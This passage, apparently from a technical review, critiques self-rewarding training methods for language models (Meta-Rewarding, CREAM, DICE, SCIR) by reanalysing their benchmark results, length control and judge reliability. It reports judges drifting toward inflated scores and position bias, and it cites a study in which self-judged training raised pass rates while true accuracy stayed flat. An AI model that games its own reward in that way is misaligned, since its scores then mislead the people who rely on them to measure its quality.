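Suppose the scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The chosen answer can then be any that scores 4.2 or more, and the rejected answer any that scores 4.0 or less. The best and worst answers differ by a full point, but the two in the training pair may differ by only 0.2. The rule therefore gives up some of the difference in quality to get a difference in length.

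The team tested the rule by varying $\rho$ in the fourth round. In the self-rewarding run, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters and lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0%. The LC win rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%, but that change is too small to separate from noise, so whether the rule improves it is uncertain. In the Meta-Rewarding run, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.4 also shortened the average answer, from 2,212 to 2,003 characters.

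### The two training runs

Each round used 5,000 prompts from the 70B project. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer eleven times, for up to 385,000 judgments per round. All four rounds were preference rounds, because supervised fine-tuning came before the first.

That fine-tuning used only the judging examples from the 70B experiment, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already follow instructions. The model trained as a judge only in rounds 1 and 2, and in rounds 3 and 4 it trained on answer pairs alone. Wu and colleagues explain that the meta-judge's position bias persisted and prevented further improvement in the third round.

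The baseline was a self-rewarding run that started from the same fine-tuned model but had no meta-judge. The paper labels it "self-rewarding with length control", but its appendix shows that the two runs used different length control after round 1. In round 1, both used $\rho=0$ and a 2,500-character limit on chosen answers. The baseline kept $\rho=0$ in rounds 2 and 3 and used $\rho=0.1$ in round 4, while Meta-Rewarding used $\rho=0.32$ in rounds 2 and 3 and $\rho=0.4$ in round 4.

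The compared models also differed in how long they had trained. In every round the team trained for ten passes over the data but kept an earlier checkpoint. In round 2 they kept the baseline's checkpoint from the first pass and Meta-Rewarding's from the fourth. The paper gives no criterion for these choices. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of judge training.

### Scores after each round

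| Stage | LC win rate: self-rewarding | LC win rate: Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard: self-rewarding | Arena-Hard: Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 22.92% | 22.92% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Fine-tuned on judging data | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
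| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

On AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding gained 2.4, 4.8, 2.8 and 4.0 points in its four rounds, with no sign of a plateau. The baseline gained 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points. In this experiment, the only evidence that self-rewarding saturates rapidly is the baseline's flat last round, which came right after its largest gain.

The gap between the two methods was 0.9 points after the first round, 2.3 after the second, 0.6 after the third and 3.95 after the fourth. By the same rough calculation as for the 70B model, the standard error of each gap is about 2.4 points, so the final gap is about 1.6 standard errors and the earlier ones are at most one. A paired analysis might find a clearer difference.

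The methods are even harder to tell apart on Arena-Hard. The baseline was ahead after round 3 and 1.8 points behind after round 4, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±2 points. The baseline's drop from 28.2% to 27.3% is well within that interval, so it is not evidence that the model got worse. On MT-Bench, Meta-Rewarding rose from 7.94 after fine-tuning to 8.34 in round 3 and 8.29 in round 4, while the baseline reached 8.03, slightly below the seed model's 8.12. These scores favor Meta-Rewarding only weakly, because MT-Bench separates similar models poorly.

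The team did not ask people to compare the answers. On AlpacaEval, the trained model improved on the seed model in 17 of 18 topic categories. The gain in mathematics was only slight, and the 70B model had not improved there.

### How much of the gain belongs to the method

The total gain from 22.92% to 39.44% is 16.5 points. Initial fine-tuning on judging data, before any preference round, accounts for 2.55 of these. The self-rewarding baseline, which has no meta-judge, then added 10.0 points. The remaining 3.95 points, about a quarter of the total, come from the differences between Meta-Rewarding and the baseline.

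The fine-tuning effect may be even smaller than it looks. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues report that their own evaluation of the seed model gave an LC win rate of 24.57% rather than 22.92%, probably because they used a different inference template. Against that higher baseline, fine-tuning added only 0.9 points. Such a small gain seems plausible, because the learning rate for fine-tuning was a hundredth of the rate for DPO. The gap between the two baseline figures also shows that small differences on this benchmark are unreliable, since the template alone may move a score by 1.65 points.

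### What judge training did to the judge

Wu and colleagues tested the judge against judgments by GPT-4 and by people. In the GPT-4 test, which is close to the judge's task in training, the model ranked seven answers from the seed model, and GPT-4 then compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers. The human test used 190 prompts from Open Assistant with 580 answers that volunteers had ranked.

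| Stage | Agreement with GPT-4: self-rewarding | Agreement with GPT-4: Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people: self-rewarding | Agreement with people: Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on judging data | 61.66% | 61.66% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| Round 1 | 55.17% | 60.06% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| Round 2 | 54.89% | 61.57% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| Round 3 | 61.13% | 63.43% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
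| Round 4 | 64.44% | 64.50% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

The paper emphasizes that after round 2, the trained judge led the baseline in agreement with GPT-4 by 6.7 points, or 12.3 with ties excluded. This lead came from a drop in the baseline's agreement, since the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 no more often than it had before the first round. The baseline later recovered, and by round 4 the two judges agreed with GPT-4 equally often, although only one had trained on judgments.

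The judge's agreement with people peaked at 66.6% after round 2 and then fell to 63.0%, about where it had been before the first round. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written answers in the test. They may be right, but in that case the test can't show that the judge got better at grading the model's own answers.

The trained judge did outperform the baseline in one further test, which used 170 fixed pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had given a consistent verdict. It agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of them, compared with 53.0% for the baseline. Guessing would give 50%, and with 170 pairs each figure has a standard error of nearly four percentage points.

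After two rounds of judge training, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers had also risen, from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. The likely cause is the meta-judge's growing preference for judgments with higher scores, which it chose in 63% of cases in the first round and 98% in the second, after one round of training. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the one that came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

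Together, these figures suggest that the second round of judge training taught the model little beyond giving higher scores. The meta-judge chose the judgment that gave the higher score, or chose mostly by position if the scores were equal. Showing each pair in both orders would largely cancel the position bias. The meta-judge's decisions therefore carried almost no information about which judgment had the better reasoning.

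Wu and colleagues count this drift among their limitations, since scores near the maximum leave little room to separate good answers from better ones. They also noticed that the judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole numbers. These finer scores may have helped by separating answers that would otherwise have tied. Judge training might therefore have been useful because it produced finer scores, without making the judge more accurate.

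Language models often score answers too generously, even without judge training. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without such training gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples of reasoning, which made its scores almost useless for ranking them. A rising score also doesn't imply better answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts on school mathematics problems, with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can grow unusually large in a model with such low accuracy.

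### Does a better judge explain the gain?

One way to check is to compare when the judge improved with when the answers improved. In each round, the model from the end of the previous round ranks the answers. Both methods therefore used the same judge in round 1, and judge training could affect the rankings only from round 2 onward. The judge from the end of round 2 agreed best with people, and it ranked the answers for round 3. In that round, Meta-Rewarding gained 2.8 points, less than the baseline's 4.5. Its large advantage came in round 4, when its judge agreed somewhat less with people.

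The timing of these differences does not support the explanation, though they are too noisy to refute it. Differences in length control and checkpoints could also explain the gap. The length-control explanation looks weak, because the baseline reached only 35.8% in round 4 even with $\rho=0.3$, so stricter control in that round alone would not have closed the gap. The team did not test stricter control in the earlier rounds or match the checkpoints.

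Like the 70B experiment, Meta-Rewarding did not include a run with a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the judge. One round with a separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, gave an LC win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% from self-judging, perhaps because the reward model is itself biased toward length. SPPO, which uses a separate reward model throughout, reached 38.8% from the same seed model, so a model can make nearly the same gain as Meta-Rewarding without training its own judge.

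The 2024 version of the paper presents as a hypothesis the claim that the untrained judge limits self-rewarding. The conference version of November 2025 states this outright, although the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results are the same. The evidence fits the earlier wording better. Meta-Rewarding probably does somewhat better than the baseline on AlpacaEval, but the experiment can't identify why.

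### When the good and bad answers grow alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains differently why self-rewarding slows down. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so the chosen and rejected answers in each pair become closer in quality. In a self-rewarding run with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its initial size.

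The paper links this to the DPO gradient, which depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, the paper derives the bound

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\;\le\;C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

where $C$ is a finite constant for the pair. As the representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero and the training signal vanishes. The proof treats text as a continuous quantity, which it is not, so the bound is better taken as an intuition than as a prediction of when training will stop. The self-rewarding run did not in fact collapse. Its LC win rate rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over four preference rounds.

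The remedy is to take the two halves of a pair from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best answer is the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring answer from either model.
2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place.
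3. DPO on the improved pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Each round needs two DPO runs, so the paper compares two rounds of the new method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. This equalizes the number of DPO runs but not the number of answers sampled per prompt. The new method reached an LC win rate of 27.9% and an Arena-Hard score of 14.6%, compared with 19.9% and 8.8% for self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged the benchmarks, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for Meta-Rewarding.

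Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers. Without the future model, the LC win rate over four rounds was 14.4%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 25.7%. This version achieved nearly three-quarters of the full method's advantage over self-rewarding. But its gain shrank to about one point by the fourth round, even though weak answers from the initial model were still available. More contrast raised the level at which the gains flattened but did not prevent the plateau. The full method ran for two rounds, which is too few to show whether it would do better.

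The advantage also varied widely between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best LC win rate was 34.0% with the new method and 21.5% with self-rewarding. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 38.7% and 35.6%, and the raw win rates differed by less than a point. The self-rewarding baseline for Llama-3.1-70B comes closest to repeating the original 70B experiment on general instructions. It raised the raw win rate from 12.8% to 32.9%, but the figures are for the best round only.

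Meta-Rewarding's length rule works against this idea because it is designed to accept pairs with a smaller difference in score. The two methods could still complement each other, since one changes which answers form a pair and the other changes the judge. The 2025 paper lists combining them as future work. The version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 instead extends the method to online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

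### Training a judge on something other than its own opinion

Meta-Rewarding uses the same model to judge answers and to judge those judgments. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, object that stacked judges share the same biases, so the upper layer mostly checks consistency rather than truth. The drift toward high scores fits that objection well. Their survey also describes Meta-Rewarding's gains as levelling off, which is true of the judge's agreement with people but not of the policy's LC win rate.

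Work from 2025 and 2026 handles the problem in several ways. *Grad2Reward* (2026) avoids it by using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, to keep the signal stable. *EvoLM* (2026) also keeps the judge's weights fixed but trains a second model to write the grading criteria, rewarding that model when its criteria lead to correct rankings of the policy's answers. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains the judge by rewarding output that a program can parse. This reward keeps the loop running but doesn't depend on whether the scores are right.

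The strongest evidence for training the judge comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which trains three models together: a Challenger that writes hard tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. The Judge learns from pairs of answers whose order does not depend on its own scores. Some pairs rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. Others rank an answer that the models assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks above the Solver's direct answer.

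These labels are assumptions, so Chu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 check them. It agreed with the Solver-over-Challenger labels 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. Its agreement with the subtask labels rose from 21% in the first iteration to over 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70 to 80%.

They also ran the frozen-judge comparison that Meta-Rewarding lacks. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as Challenger and Solver, the frozen-judge version did about as well as the trained-judge version for three iterations and then levelled off, while the trained-judge version was still improving at the tenth. The trained-judge version finished 4.4 points higher on average across three open-ended benchmarks and 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable answers. The trained Judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models.

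This is good evidence that a frozen judge can limit training and that updating the judge inside the loop can help. It does not show that Meta-Rewarding's method works, because the Judge in J-Zero is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data. Ten J-Zero iterations are also not comparable to ten preference rounds, because they include only 150 Solver update steps in total (15 each), while a single pass over 5,000 answer pairs takes about 156 steps at Meta-Rewarding's batch size of 32. Chu and colleagues leave open whether a language model that writes out its judgments could learn in the same way.

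## Self-rewarding with 7B and 8B models: CREAM, DICE and self-consistent rewards

Llama 2 70B wrote out a grade for each of its answers. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often do this badly, so several studies from 2024 and 2025 had them rank answers by implicit reward instead. In these studies, plain self-rewarding usually stopped helping after one or two preference rounds, and some models finished worse than they started. Two of the three main remedies rely on a model's ranking only to the extent that a second ranking agrees with it.

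### Ranking answers without a grading prompt

The implicit reward, familiar from the DPO loss, is $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio. In round $t$ it is

$$\hat r_t(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier version of it. This score replaces the written grade in picking the best and worst answers, so judging an answer takes only one pass over its text by each of the two models.

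The scores are also continuous, so they rarely tie, while written grades often do. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Mistral-7B-Instruct graded its answers out of five, and only about 3,000 prompts per round yielded a usable pair. Runs that used implicit reward had 4,000 pairs in every round.

The main reason for the switch is accuracy. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 on its own rankings and measured its average accuracy on five tests. One preference round with a grading prompt lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 77.6%, while one round with implicit reward raised it to 81.0%. In the Mistral experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model with a grading prompt did no better than guessing on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, choosing the better answer about 50% of the time.

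A grading prompt can still work at this size. It worked for the self-rewarding baseline in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, but the researchers first fine-tuned the model on judging examples and had it judge every answer eleven times.

Studies disagree on how well the implicit reward judges answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. However, the pairs came from the team's own training set, in which the implicit reward, with a correction for length, had already picked the best and worst of sixteen answers. The test therefore favored pairs with the largest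 differences in implicit reward. By contrast, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that explicit preference models labelled generated answers more accurately than the implicit reward did.

### How an early ranking error reinforces itself

The implicit reward measures how much training has already raised the probability of an answer, so it mostly reflects the rankings of earlier rounds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the circularity as a lemma: a policy is already the best solution to the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward. One can check this by putting the implicit reward into the exact solution from the first section:

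$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_t(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

If the reference stays the same, maximizing this reward leaves the policy where it is. Iterative training often moves the reference forward to $\pi_t$, and the exact solution then becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

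The new round repeats the change that training has already made.

Suppose a model starts equally likely to give a right answer A and a wrong answer B. A mistaken ranking in the first round makes B 2.7 times as likely as A. The implicit reward now favors B, so the second round raises that ratio to 7.4. If the third round compares the policy with its immediate predecessor, the ratio rises to 20, even though the model has received no new evidence about either answer.

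Actual DPO training uses only the order of the two answers, not the size of the reward, and training on other prompts can undo a mistake. The loop also strengthens correct rankings, so whether it helps depends largely on how often the early rankings were right about the kind of answers the model gives.

Wang and colleagues describe self-rewarding as two alternating steps. The first picks the labels that give the lowest DPO loss under the current model, and the second trains the model on those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, so the loop provably converges, but a low loss only means that the model fits the labels it chose.

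### Plain self-rewarding on five tests

The CREAM experiments, from October 2024, fine-tuned Llama-3 and Llama-2 models of about 7 billion parameters, each on 3,400 Open Assistant examples. Rounds of preference optimization followed, using prompts from the same dataset and from the training sets of five tasks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The policy generated five answers to each prompt and ranked them by implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference.

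The evaluation counted exact matches with the correct answers on the five test sets and used no language model as a judge, so longer or more polished answers could not earn extra credit. But the training prompts closely resembled the test questions, so the results are weak evidence about performance in general chat.

The team also ran a variant with an external judge, the reward model InternLM2, which they made more accurate by giving it the tasks' correct answers. The table shows average accuracy across the five tests. Only two of the Llama-3 runs continued past the second round.

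| Preference rounds | Llama-3: self-rewarding | Llama-3: CREAM | Llama-3: external judge | Llama-2: self-rewarding | Llama-2: CREAM | Llama-2: external judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% | 80.24% | 49.35% | 49.35% | 49.35% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 83.09% | 48.00% | 48.83% | 58.86% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 82.12% | 40.08% | 50.51% | 59.35% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% | – | – | – | – |
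| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% | – | – | – | – |

The tests have between 500 and about 2,400 questions each, so the average has a standard error of roughly half a point. For Llama-3, the first two rounds of plain self-rewarding therefore amount to a plateau. Between the third and fifth rounds, its average fell by almost eleven points, far more than the standard error. Its GSM8K accuracy ended at 59.3%, down from 78.4% before the first round.

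Llama-2 got worse much sooner. It lost nearly eight points in its second round, with drops of more than ten points on each of ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. With the external judge, the same model gained ten points over the same two rounds, so it could learn from its own answers if it wasn't the one ranking them.

Model size does not fully explain the difference between the two models. Llama-2 13B, which is larger than the Llama-3 model, also declined under plain self-rewarding, from 55.4% to 54.9% and then 49.3%. A low starting score does not always lead to a collapse either. A base version of Llama-3 that had only the short fine-tuning started much lower than Llama-2, at 34.5%, but rose slightly to 35.6%.

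Accuracy can also fall in the second round without self-rewarding. With the external judge, Llama-3's average fell from 83.1% to 82.1%, a larger decline than in its second round under self-rewarding. The whole loss came from GSM8K, where accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 76.0%, while the average of the other four tests hardly changed. The small decline under self-rewarding is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model's judging had gone wrong.

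### CREAM: softer labels when rankings disagree

Wang and colleagues blamed the decline on overconfident labels. DPO requires a winner and a loser even when two answers are about equally good, and a model that learns these arbitrary choices can carry them into the next round. To counter this, they had the previous version of the model rank the same answers and weakened the labels when its ranking differed from the current model's.

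Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings match. It takes every pair of answers, counts how many the rankings order the same way and how many they order oppositely, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. CREAM converts tau into a consistency rate between 0 and 1:

$$\tau=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{opposite}}}{n_{\text{same}}+n_{\text{opposite}}},\qquad C=\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

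If there are no ties, $C$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree. Five answers make ten pairs, so agreement on four pairs gives a tau of −0.2 and a $C$ of 0.4.

The training loss then mixes the model's ranking with the reverse ranking:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

For plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, the paper reports an average tau of −0.22 between the first two models. This gives $C=(−0.22+1)/2=0.39$, so the loss would weight the model's own order by 0.39 and the opposite order by 0.61.

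The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two implicit rewards widens, but the mixed loss is lowest at a finite margin of $\log\big(C/(1-C)\big)$. This target margin is about 2.4 when $C=0.92$, which clearly favors the chosen answer, and zero when $C=0.5$. When $C=0.39$, it is −0.45, so training slightly favors the answer that the model ranked last.

This reversal may have happened in CREAM's first preference round. An appendix gives an average consistency rate of 0.39 for that round's training samples, although a table in the main text lists 0.73 for CREAM's first two models. The team considers 0.39 acceptable because it is far from a complete reversal.

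The low rate may also be weak evidence about the quality of the ranking. The first round has no earlier implicit reward to compare with, so the team used the log-probability that the initial model assigned to each answer. The current model's implicit reward subtracts that same log-probability, which tends to make the two rankings disagree. A value below 0.5 could therefore result partly from this subtraction.

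### What kept CREAM from declining

With CREAM's softer labels, Llama-3 gained 1.5 points in the first round and 1.7 in the second. The third round added only 0.3, and the next two together lowered the score by 0.9. CREAM plateaued after two rounds, while the plain version lost more than ten points. On Llama-2, CREAM prevented the collapse but added only about one point in total. In the 13-billion-parameter run, it gained two points.

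Most of the protection on Llama-2 seems to have come from weaker training on the model's own labels. A version with a fixed consistency rate, chosen by trying several values, finished at 49.95%, just below CREAM's 50.51%. Another variant, which penalized moving away from the reference, finished at 48.08%. Both avoided the fall to 40% without measuring whether the rankings agreed.

Measuring agreement did help on Llama-3. The fixed rate gave 81.3% after two rounds, the penalty gave 81.8%, and reducing the weight of the DPO loss to a quarter gave 81.3%. CREAM's 83.4% is, by a rough calculation, more than two standard errors above each of these, though the team reports only one run of each.

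CREAM's main algorithm averages the consistency rate over all prompts and applies that single number to every pair. It therefore cannot favor reliable pairs over unreliable ones within a round, although the paper describes it as learning mainly from the reliable ones. When the team gave each prompt its own rate, accuracy after two rounds was lower, at 82.2%. They think five answers are too few to estimate a rate for one prompt. The main version's gains must then come from adjusting the overall strength of the labels in each round.

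### DICE: correcting for length and reusing old data

Chen and colleagues published their method, DICE, in June 2024. Its seed models, Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B, had both already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The first implicit reward therefore contained information from outside the model, whereas CREAM's reflected only supervised fine-tuning.

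Each round samples sixteen answers to a prompt and scores them with a length penalty:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(y)=\hat r(y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in characters. The team searches for the $\alpha$ at which chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. In the first Zephyr round, chosen answers would have been 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones on average, but with $\alpha=0.023$ they were 21 characters shorter. Unlike CREAM, DICE computes the reward by comparing each policy with its immediate predecessor, and the current policy becomes the reference for the next round of DPO.

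Most of the gain in length-controlled (LC) win rate depended on the length penalty. Zephyr started at an LC win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. One round of training on self-generated pairs raised this to 18.9% with the penalty, but only to 13.3% without it. Without the penalty, the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 15.4% and answers averaged 2,570 characters. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and lowered the LC win rate to 14.4%.

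DICE's second addition is experience replay, which mixes some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into each round's new data. This was meant to keep the model from forgetting earlier training and from relying too much on a flawed judge. The best mixture was 50% old pairs for Zephyr and 10% for Llama-3. Compared with using no old pairs, these mixtures raised the LC win rate from 18.9% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 26.9% to 27.6% for Llama-3. Both gains are within the benchmark's sampling error.

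### Two rounds of gains and a fall in the third

Chen and colleagues compared DICE with a version of self-rewarding in which the model graded its own answers with the five-point prompt, without first being trained on judging examples. The table shows LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Preference rounds | Zephyr: DICE | Zephyr: grading prompt | Llama-3: DICE | Llama-3: grading prompt |
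|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.69% | 12.69% | 18.20% | 18.20% |
| 1 | 19.03% | 15.36% | 25.08% | 20.30% |
| 2 | 20.71% | 14.14% | 27.55% | 21.80% |
| 3 | 14.02% | 13.95% | 20.61% | 16.86% |

DICE raised Zephyr's score by 8.0 points and Llama-3's by 9.35 over two rounds, with most of the improvement in the first. The second-round gains of 1.7 and 2.5 points are too small to distinguish from a plateau on this benchmark alone.

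Arena-Hard is a useful check because the team had tuned its settings on AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard used a different judge, Mistral Large. Llama-3's Arena-Hard score rose from 22.3% to 33.5% after the first round and 39.1% after the second, so the second round probably did help. Zephyr's score rose from 10.2% to 18.2% and then 18.5%, which looks like a plateau.

Some of the Llama-3 gain came from more training on the old data. Two further rounds of DPO on the original pairs, with the reference model updated between them, gave an LC win rate of 22.5%. New answers and implicit rewards account for the other five points. The same extra training lowered Zephyr's LC win rate from 13.4% to 4.6% in the second round.

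In the third round, DICE lost 6.7 points on Zephyr and 6.9 on Llama-3, which erased most of its earlier gains. Each loss is more than three standard errors if one treats the 805 comparisons as independent. The raw win rates also fell, so the length adjustment did not cause the decline. The Llama-3 baseline with a grading prompt dropped from 21.8% to 16.9%, about 2.5 standard errors, and finished below the seed model. The same baseline on Zephyr had already stopped improving after the first round.

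The drop occurred with both kinds of self-judge, so implicit reward cannot be its only cause. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round, while other studies changed them. They suggested that new prompts might reduce the drop, but did not test this.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. The Mistral study drew 4,000 prompts at random for each round. With implicit reward, the LC win rate dipped slightly in the first round and then rose in the second and third, which fits the hypothesis. But with a grading prompt, the same model peaked after the first round despite the new prompts. CREAM's long run on Llama-3 lists about 9,600 training samples in each of five rounds, far more in total than its pool of 21,000 prompts, so it must have reused prompts if each sample was one prompt. The model still stayed within a point of its peak. Reuse may make a decline more likely, but it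 doesn't always lead to one.

### When two judges inside one model disagree

A model trained by self-rewarding can rank its answers by grading them in words or by using its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, from February 2025, compared the two methods on Mistral-7B. They ranked 49.5% of new pairs differently after the first preference round, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third.

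Two judges whose choices were unrelated would also disagree half the time. One judge that guesses is enough to produce 50% disagreement, however good the other is, so this rate does not show that both are useless. The RewardBench results suggest that the written judge is the one guessing, since it scored about 50% on its own.

The disagreement was almost as high, at 48% to 50%, on pairs the model had just trained on. The paper's explanation is that the implicit reward usually reproduces the training labels, which came from the earlier version of the written judge. If so, the written judge reversed about half of its own decisions from one round to the next.

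The proposed fix, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two judges to agree on the probability that the first answer in a pair is better. The implicit judge computes its estimate as the logistic function of the reward difference. The written judge only has to name the better answer, and SCIR averages its probabilities over two prompts and both orders of the answers.

If $P$ is the implicit judge's distribution over the two possible verdicts and $Q$ is the written judge's, the consistency loss is

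$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{1}_P\big[D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)\big]+\mathbb{1}_Q\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+H(P)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_P$ is 1 if the implicit judge gives either verdict a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{1}_Q$ is defined the same way for the written judge. The KL term pulls one judge toward the other, which stays fixed for that term. The entropy $H$ is highest at an even split, so minimizing it makes the judge more decisive.

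Suppose the implicit judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 and the written judge gives it 0.6. Only the implicit judge passes the threshold, so training moves the written judge toward 0.9, even if the more confident judge is wrong. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both judges currently pick the same winner. The model relabels the pairs at every step, so the labels can change during a round.

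The table shows LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The external judge is Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Preference rounds | Mistral-7B: grading prompt | Mistral-7B: implicit reward | Mistral-7B: external judge | Mistral-7B: SCIR | Mistral-7B-Instruct: grading prompt | Mistral-7B-Instruct: SCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.65% | 10.66% | 10.18% | 10.81% | 23.52% | 22.06% |
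| 1 | 12.58% | 10.43% | 12.09% | 14.51% | 26.74% | 28.81% |
| 2 | 11.37% | 12.52% | 14.09% | 18.49% | 24.82% | 34.83% |
| 3 | 10.74% | 14.15% | 15.91% | 24.92% | 24.01% | 35.02% |

SCIR improved Mistral-7B by 14 points, with the largest gain in the last round. The Instruct model improved by 13 points in two rounds and then plateaued. Accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU hardly changed, so the benefit was in chat answers, not mathematics or general knowledge.

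The Instruct run with a grading prompt also shows that raw win rates can be misleading. Its raw win rate rose every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its LC win rate peaked after the first round and then fell back almost to its starting value.

Agreement between the judges may not be the main reason SCIR beats the baselines. Its written judge differs from theirs, comparing two answers instead of grading each one. SCIR also updates labels during training and applies a length penalty in later rounds. In the third round on Mistral-7B, removing the consistency loss reduced the LC win rate from 24.9% to 22.7%, and removing the agreement-based selection of pairs reduced it to 22.4%. Each drop is about one standard error, and both versions still gained about four points over the previous round. Either part may help, but neither accounts for most of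 the gain by itself.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between two judges is informative only if they tend to make different mistakes. If one judge is right with probability $a$, the other with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, then the chance that they are right when they agree is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two independent judges are each 70% accurate, they are right on about 84% of the pairs on which they agree. The figure falls to 70% if the second judge guesses at random, or if both judges make exactly the same mistakes and therefore agree on every pair.

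Self-rewarding judges are likely to share mistakes. CREAM compares two successive versions of one model, and the later version has trained on the earlier one's rankings. SCIR's judges use the same weights, and training pushes them toward the same verdict. In the Mistral experiments, RewardBench labels were more accurate for pairs on which the judges agreed, so agreement has some value as a filter. But these pairs may be easier, and their accuracy gives no information about the mistakes that both judges make.

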